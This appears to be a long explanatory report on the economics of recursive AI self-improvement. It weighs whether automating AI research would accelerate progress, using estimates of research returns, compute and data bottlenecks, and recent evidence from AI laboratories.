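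AI might also change the idea production function, as Coey notes, by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work. The slower simulation is very sensitive to such a change. Jones and Tonetti summarize the feedback between ideas, automation and output in a number, Φ, which is proportional to λ/(1−φ). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. It is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. Raising φ from −2 to about −1.85 would push Φ past 1 in the slower simulation, and the earlier estimate of φ for an AI that escapes the burden of knowledge was higher still, at −1.3. Near the threshold, an explosion would still take a very long time, so this affects the ultimate outcome more than the next few decades.

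The widest disagreement is about speed. The blog Bayesian Investor, whose author heard Jones speak in 2026, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blog argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour, and that robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many kinds of task.

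The data can't rule out a break with the past, and the faster simulation shows that Jones and Tonetti don't rule one out either. But the evidence for 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that physical work will follow. Driverless cars are a discouraging precedent. They completed a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and Jones notes that replacing human drivers has already taken more than 20 years. Office work has not been fully automated either. Anthropic has every reason to advertise what its models can do, but its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (August 2026) that there was still no job in which AI systematically handled all the tasks.

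Firms may not have to automate every task, because they can reorganise work so that some tasks are no longer needed. Supermarkets, for example, removed the need for staff to fetch goods from behind a counter by putting the goods on open shelves, where customers could fetch their own. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new ways of doing the same old task, as when a tractor replaced an ox and plough. On that view, the measured historical rate of automation already includes reorganisation. The rate could still rise if AI made it worthwhile to redesign whole businesses around machines, much as factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after their owners rebuilt them around the motors.

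The effect on growth also depends on which tasks still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia. Bayesian Investor replies that some of these may resist automation, but that an expanding industrial economy doesn't need them. That only partly answers the concern about GDP, which measures what people pay for, because people who can buy almost everything else cheaply would spend more of their income on care and teaching. The reply is stronger for research, since designing a chip or training a model doesn't require anyone to run a kindergarten. Weak links could therefore hold down GDP growth for decades after AI research no longer has any.

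## If AI does all the research, does progress speed up or fade?

If AI does all AI research, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one but also leaves harder improvements to find. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. People argued for decades about which effect is stronger before anyone tried to measure them.

### The argument in words

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for acceleration in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good takes it for granted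 that this step repeats.

The AI researcher François Chollet disagreed in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while its resources grew exponentially. He expected rising difficulty and bottlenecks to hold back self-improving AI in the same way. The philosopher David Thorstad made a similar case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He added that computer hardware had improved exponentially for decades while performance at tasks such as chess had improved only about linearly.

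Good's argument leaves out how long each step takes. If the first successor takes a year to design, the second two years and the third four, every machine is better than the last but there is no explosion. Chollet's comparison is also incomplete, because a better telescope helps astronomers without creating more of them, while an AI model that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

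Progress in chess is linear when measured in Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord notes that the same progress is exponential in the odds of winning. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) converts the Elo ratings of the chess program Stockfish into computing power. By its formula, 99 Elo points are equivalent to about a doubling of computing power, so a program that gains 99 points a year about doubles its efficiency every year. Efficiency is the more useful scale for the feedback loop because it determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run.

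### When the loop speeds up

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and keep the number and quality of chips fixed. If AI does all the research, research effort R is proportional to A. The idea production function then becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(λ+φ)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = constant × A^(λ+φ−1)

As AI improves, its growth rate rises if the return to research, r = λ/(1−φ), is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, doubling all the research ever done produces 1.2 doublings of AI, which more than doubles the workforce for the next round. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows too little to make up for the harder problems. For growth to accelerate, φ only has to exceed 1−λ, rather than 1 as with constant effort, because the number of researchers grows as the technology improves.

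The simplest case is φ = 0, where r equals λ. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. Each doubling therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the previous one at r = 1.2, and 1.15 times as long at r = 0.8. The table shows how many years AI would need to reach a given multiple of its starting efficiency if the first doubling took one year.

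| Efficiency (start = 1) | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| About 1,000 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| About 1 million | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinite | 7.7 | never | never |

The doubling times at r = 1.2 add up to 7.7 years, because 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1/(1 − 0.87). The three columns look much alike for the first few doublings. AI becomes 32 times as efficient in 3.9 years in the fastest case and 6.7 years in the slowest, and measurement errors could easily hide that difference.

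A λ of 1.2 is unusual because it means researchers help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.17, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and the total is 9.2 years. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the individual values of λ and φ.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate how progress could speed up or fade with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, all the doublings together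 take eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress fades only if each doubling needs more than twice as many papers as the one before.

### Fading can still be fast

Research effort would also jump at the start of full automation. According to Eth and Davidson, the computing power used to train a leading model in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it after training, and they expect that number to reach many millions. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guess that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two.

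Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would become about 30 times as efficient within a year, even though progress was slowing throughout. The second year would bring only about two more doublings. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the whole series would take less than three months.

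The size of the jump is uncertain. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. But later gains in efficiency would reduce the computing time needed, so a slow start would not by itself prevent acceleration.

### What would end an acceleration?

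Nobody expects the last row of the table to come true. Software can only become so efficient on a given set of chips, and r must fall as software approaches that limit. Ord lists several ceilings AI could reach, including the best performance possible with neural networks and the best possible with silicon chips. AI could also run out of useful training data, or stop improving earlier because of limitations in the system that started the process.

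A ceiling would slow progress well before AI reached it. A simple way to model this is to multiply the growth rate by 1 − A/K, where K is the ceiling, as in the logistic curve that biologists use for populations running out of room. With φ = 0 and r = 1.2, the growth rate then peaks when A is a sixth of K. The peak is about 2.3 times the initial rate if the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, and about nine times if the ceiling is a million times the starting level. An r slightly above 1 therefore produces a dramatic acceleration only if there is a lot of room for improvement.

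The time each improvement takes also limits progress. The equation for dA/dt assumes that every tiny advance immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, developers have to design and train a better system before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that AI can reach infinite capability by a finite date only if capability grows without bound and the generation times add up to a finite total.

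If each generation of AI takes half as long to develop as the last, even an endless series of generations takes a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers kept doubling the speed of computers, and therefore their own speed, the first doubling might take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of four years. But if every generation takes at least a few weeks, only a finite number fit into any period, so growth can never become infinite, however large each improvement is.

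Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. The first takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of three months set by training runs and experiments. AI progress speeds up for about seven and a half years, then settles at a steady 16-fold improvement a year. Ord considers a path like this plausible, with progress accelerating while automation shortens development time, continuing at a fast but steady rate once that time reaches its minimum, and finally levelling off.

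The loops differ in length. An AI agent might improve the software tools around it within seconds, but a better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because the tools around a model are only a small part of what makes it good at research.

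He also warns against reading too much into a short run of data. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but capability would still be finite at every date even if this pattern continued forever. A few years of measurements can show that progress is speeding up, but not how long it will keep doing so.

### Estimates of r

If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first rate divided by the second. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. For computer chips, the growth rates that Bloom and colleagues found give an r of about 5. The table lists estimates for software and AI.

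| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | not given | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | not given | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 | not given | Eth and Davidson, from Epoch |
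| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |

The earlier estimates come from Epoch AI, the research organisation where Erdil and colleagues worked. For computer vision, Epoch measured how far the computing power needed to train a system to a given accuracy had fallen, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's economic model of AI automation, uses an r of 1.25 for software. The last two estimates are by Ho and Whitfill (2025). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes them in a comparison and also cites Davidson and Houlden's (2025) estimate of 1.2 for computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

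Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Taken at face value, these estimates are weak evidence that progress would speed up.

The answer can depend on what counts as research effort. Suppose AI efficiency doubles every year. If effort is measured by the staff of the leading laboratories, and that also doubles every year, r is 1. If it is measured by the number of AI researchers worldwide, and that grows by 25% a year, r is 3.1. Erdil and colleagues had hoped to use the data to choose the best measure of effort, but often no measure explained progress much better than assuming that effort had no effect.

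Erdil and colleagues found the same problem in the TFP data from Bloom and colleagues. Effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data were about as useful for separating λ from φ as three independent observations. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. They estimate an r of about 0.25 if λ is positive, but the data alone are weak evidence that it is. The φ of −2 for the US economy has the same weakness, because it was calculated from these data by assuming a λ of 1.

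Laboratories also used far more computing power for experiments over the same years, and if that produced part of the software progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, and such a jump can greatly affect an estimate based on a decade of data.

The loop depends on how much computing power it takes to run an AI researcher, but the vision estimates measure how much it takes to train a system. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this mismatch. They add that developers can use more efficient training to build more capable models, and that these new abilities matter more than the reduction in computing power. If so, estimates based only on efficiency are too low.

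Finally, an r measured on human researchers may not apply to AI researchers. Copies of the same model could duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. In the alignment study by Chen and colleagues, for example, the agents mostly settled on one method for each fault. If λ fell from 1 to 0.7 and φ stayed the same, an r of 1.4 would fall to 0.98, and progress would slowly fade instead of accelerating.

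### When one field's progress speeds up another

An r for software alone assumes that nothing else improves. But better AI could also help design better chips, which would run more AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops. In one, progress in each research sector makes research in the others more productive. In the other, higher economic output pays for more research. Explosive growth in their model requires the two loops together to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

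A version with two sectors shows why the combination can accelerate when neither sector would alone. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency times chip performance, AI does all the software research, and it does a share a of the hardware research. If software and hardware improve at rates g_S and g_H, the number of AI researchers grows at g_S + g_H. Steady growth then requires

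g_S = r_S × (g_S + g_H)

g_H = a × r_H × (g_S + g_H)

where r_S and r_H are the returns to research in software and hardware. Adding the two equations shows that growth can be steady only if r_S + a·r_H equals 1. If the sum is greater than 1, growth accelerates.

If AI fully automates both sectors, returns of 0.6 in each are enough for progress to accelerate, because their sum, 1.2, is above 1. If r_S is 0.83, the estimate for computer chess, progress from software research alone fades. But if r_H is 5, the value for chips, automating just 5% of hardware research as well raises the sum to 1.08, so progress accelerates.

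Davidson and colleagues report a similar result from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. That timing depends on full automation of software research, and the infinite growth has the same limits as before. New chips also need factories, so each generation in the hardware part of the loop would take a long time.

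The two-sector calculation also assumes that σ for research tasks is 1, which favours acceleration. If σ is below 1 and people must always do 95% of hardware research, they eventually hold that sector back and the second term disappears. According to Davidson and colleagues, such bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The outcome therefore depends on both how much research AI can do at a given time and how quickly it takes over the rest.

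### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The simple condition on r treats quantity and quality as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model instead has two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip produces on the tasks AI can do, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do.

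He shows that acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and that neither can make up for the other. In the previous section's example of 100 machines and one worker, the machines could do only half of the tasks, so having ten times as many of them barely raised output. Making each one ten times as efficient would have had the same small effect. If the machines could do every task but became no more efficient, research output would stop at 101 times what the worker could produce alone, because the same chips would have to cover all the work.

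In symbols, suppose a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With fixed numbers of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if

efficiency return: λη/(1−φ) > 1

capability return: λμ/[(1−σ)(1−φ)] > 1

The efficiency condition is the earlier condition on r, adjusted by η for the difference between AI technology in general and the efficiency of running it. The capability condition becomes easier to meet as σ approaches 1, because the remaining human tasks then hold research back less. If either return is below 1, growth eventually slows. AI never takes over every task in this model, but AI progress can still accelerate forever if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

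Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold. His main evidence is the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He infers this fall from the prices of open models and combines it with three estimates based on training. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by 0.86 a year in the same terms, so the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

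For capability, he uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length doubled every 131 days from 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software rather than more computing power. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than this length and none that are longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With σ = 0.61, the capability return is 3.45.

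Capability therefore seems to meet its condition comfortably, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold. But the 95% ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either condition could fail. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are his attempt to span the published evidence, and the data describe past AI development.

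The capability estimate is the higher of the two but probably the less secure. It relies on 96 tasks with known human completion times, and longer tasks of that kind still differ from open research questions like those that the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues failed on. Ord points out that even an infinite score on METR's measure would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test. If AI research includes tasks that AI is not learning to do at all, the human share would stop shrinking and the capability return would fall to zero, whatever the trend on the other tasks.

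The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and the rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty in the forecast than all the other inputs combined. Both conditions were met in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements of how efficiently AI can do a fixed piece of research would narrow the forecast more than another record score on a test of ability.

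## Could a shortage of computing power or data stop AI from improving itself?

AI research uses chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas, but most of the models in the previous section include only the first use. Extra researchers may add little if they have no chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli's model omits this problem, so the 49% share of draws that met both of his conditions doesn't reflect it.

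### A million researchers and a fixed stock of chips

An AI laboratory uses computing power, or compute, to run experiments, such as training a small model with and without a proposed change. It also needs compute to train the models it releases and, once AI does the research, to run the AI researchers. Experiments can take most of the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for the final training of its models.

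Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips for experiments and replaces its 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones, which run on other chips. The number of experimental chips per researcher falls from 100 to a tenth of one. Each AI can still run about five half-hour tests a day on a single chip, like those in the alignment study by Chen and colleagues. But if a test needs 1,000 chips for a week, the laboratory can run only about 5,200 a year, or about one for every 190 AI researchers.

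How much the extra researchers add depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments. The table shows total research effort, which starts at 1, assuming researchers and experiments have equal weight and the number of experiments stays the same.

| σ | 1,000 times as many researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
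| 1 | 32 | unlimited |
| 2 | 266 | unlimited |

The second row corresponds to a case in Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs speeds up software progress about 30-fold. At that speed, ten years of progress would take four months. So a shortage of chips could prevent endless acceleration but still allow a dramatic burst of progress.

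Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by researchers' share of research spending must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, so φ would have to exceed 1. But with φ above 1, a constant human staff could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

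Even the middle case would overturn the optimistic estimates. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that laboratories spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. With σ = 1, that share cuts their central estimate of r from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision.

These conditions assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new algorithm halved the compute needed to run each test and each AI researcher, the same chips could run twice as many of both. The two inputs would grow together, and the condition would again be r > 1, whatever the value of σ. But a laboratory would probably use the new algorithm to train a better model with the same compute, rather than the same model with less. If useful tests have to scale with the best model, the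 laboratory could run no more of them than before.

### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies responded to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals σ:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

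If the price of compute halves relative to wages and the company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This version of the estimate gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of chips.

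The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. Testing an idea takes far more compute for a 2024 model than for a 2016 model, so Whitfill and Wu adjusted for the compute each company used to train its models that year. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Yet the companies did not switch from experiments to staff, and the share of spending on wages fell. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

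Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer, yet the answer changed completely.

The data don't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-size experiments for every company in every year, although the second version is meant to show how companies adjust that number. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI in the same year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, which is 27 times the assumed ratio. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, and a constant error would not affect the results. But if the true ratio changed over the decade,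 the estimates from both versions could be wrong.

The higher estimate is also less certain than it looks. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, although they call the results qualitatively similar. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

### Algorithms that need large computers

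Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to find the source of an earlier estimate that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the innovations made training a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7.

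Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the earlier LSTM at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and reached 352-fold when extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text added a factor of 3.7, and all other changes added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400-fold. The Transformer and the better rule account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

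On this account, much of the measured progress came from building larger computers that could exploit two inventions, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large modern models appears to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues infer from these results that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.83 at the largest scale and 0.37 at small scale.

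The evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) objects that the method extends a trend across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute. It also points out that AI abilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

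An appendix to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues gives a simple case that shows what dependence on scale could do:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves ability at 100, because a computer of this size can't use the better algorithms. Doubling T would then raise ability to 400. Under the usual assumption that ability is A × T, raising A from 10 to 1,000 would increase ability a hundredfold with no new chips. In the simple case with min(A, T), ability can't exceed T² once compute stops growing, however much research the AI does.

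Cunningham and colleagues call this an extreme case and suggest why the outcome might be better in practice. Companies were expanding their compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that bring gains at large scale. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips would instead look for algorithms that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. No one knows whether enough such algorithms exist.

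### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Researchers can run more tests on the same chips by making each test smaller. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the result at full size, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the computing power that one full-size test would use. Researchers already do this, so a constant saving wouldn't change the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derived. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from ever smaller tests.

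Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms might look worse than their rivals in small tests but be better at full scale. Yet they detected the Transformer's growing advantage using tiny models, by testing several sizes and extrapolating the trend. Critics of this extrapolation might object that small models don't reliably predict how large ones perform. That would weaken the finding about scale, but also the hope of getting by with small experiments. If small models are reliable predictors, the finding stands and small experiments work.

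AI could also choose its experiments better. If one test in ten succeeds today, an AI that chose well enough for half its tests to succeed would get five times as many discoveries from the same chips. Even perfect selection would give only ten times as many as today, unless the ideas themselves also improved. The AI judges described earlier could barely tell good research ideas from bad ones, but newer models may be better. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers in 64% of a set of AI research decisions in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

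### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count all growth in ability that compute does not explain, so they include improvements in training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data account for a large part of this measured progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025 that performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 despite having almost the same design. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training text, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks on which models are tested. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new designs on both old and new data to see where the gains come from.

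Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind by combining published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At their largest scale, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were small, though, and they note that careful filtering probably helps small models more than large ones, which can also learn from mediocre text. They also think that efficiency understates the value of the newer designs, whose main contribution was to make very large training runs possible.

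If most progress comes from data, self-improvement depends on whether AI can produce more of it. Filtering text looks easy to automate, because an AI researcher can train a small model on each filtered version and compare the scores. But most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering a fixed archive can improve models only so much before developers need new data. Millidge describes companies paying doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and building copies of popular websites for AI agents to practise on. He expects covering every human skill this way to be slow and extremely expensive.

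AI might write the new data itself. In mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, a model can generate problems, attempt them and learn from the correct solutions. It would struggle to do this in nursing or management. A shortage of data could therefore hold back abilities that matter to the rest of the economy while AI research still speeds up.

Another reply is that better algorithms need less data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who argue that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as increasing the supply of data. For example, an algorithm that learns as much from one book as its predecessor did from two has the same effect as doubling the number of books. The reply is weaker if Millidge is right, because some of the apparent saving would then have come from replacing poor data with good data.

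### Can spending on chips keep outgrowing the economy?

A laboratory with enough money could buy more chips. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the world's total AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Much of this growth depends on spending that rises far faster than GDP, which can't go on for long. If spending on AI chips started at 1% of GDP and doubled every year while GDP grew by 5%, it would reach 48% of GDP after six years.

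Long before that, spending would have to slow to the growth rate of the economy. If chips then provided 30% more compute per dollar each year, total compute would grow by about 37% a year. Algorithms that depend on scale would also improve more slowly, so both main sources of AI progress could slow at around the same time. Local opposition may slow construction sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

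Optimists reply that better AI will earn the money for more chips. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still finance most of their spending. A single company can keep expanding by winning customers from other firms, but the industry as a whole eventually needs the economy to grow. If spending on chips stays at a fixed share of GDP, this loop between revenue and chips can sustain itself without help from the research loop only if 10% more chips eventually lead to more than 10% more GDP. So far, AI's effect on GDP seems small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

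### Experiments on compute and labour

The most direct way to measure σ would be to give research teams random amounts of compute and staff and compare their progress. This is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI systems. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

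Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to distinguish between values of σ. In the example with equal weights, doubling raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. Few managers could estimate their team's progress that precisely. With ten times as many researchers, the increases would be about 80% and 330%, which are easy to tell apart. No company could hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but it could run ten times as many AI agents on the same problem while holding the compute for tests fixed.

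Ho and Whitfill also propose two kinds of experiment: testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and separating the effects of data from those of algorithms under controlled conditions. Patel and Han have begun the second kind at small scale. Finding out what happens at full scale would require a full-scale training run, which only a few companies can afford.

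## Is AI speeding up its own development today?

Until companies run such experiments, the best evidence comes from their reports of how they use AI and from how fast their models improve. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers see researchers' use of AI as the start of I. J. Good's feedback loop, while others see people using a new tool. AI can also speed up research without causing self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

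### How much of the research does AI do?

According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

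These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but they are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the research. If programming takes a fifth of the time on a project and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only 1.25 times as fast.

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that AI was still far from doing research alone. In Anthropic's chart of Claude's role, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously. In OpenAI's internal data, its models finished without human help 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three hours.

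Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the two sets of tasks differ. Unreliability also compounds over longer tasks. A model that has an 80% chance of getting each 15-minute step right, and can't recover from a mistake, has less than a 3% chance of completing 16 steps, or four hours of work.

OpenAI's measure is strict, however. A model that does four hours of work and needs one correction counts as a failure, even though it saved the researcher most of that time. The data are good evidence that full automation had not arrived by July 2026, but they are a poor measure of how much AI was helping.

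### How fast are the models improving?

If AI is speeding up research, better models should arrive sooner. Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* recounts that one of Naam's arguments in September was that progress on this index showed no sign of accelerating. Two months later, data from inside Anthropic suggested the opposite.

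For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capability index, the estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

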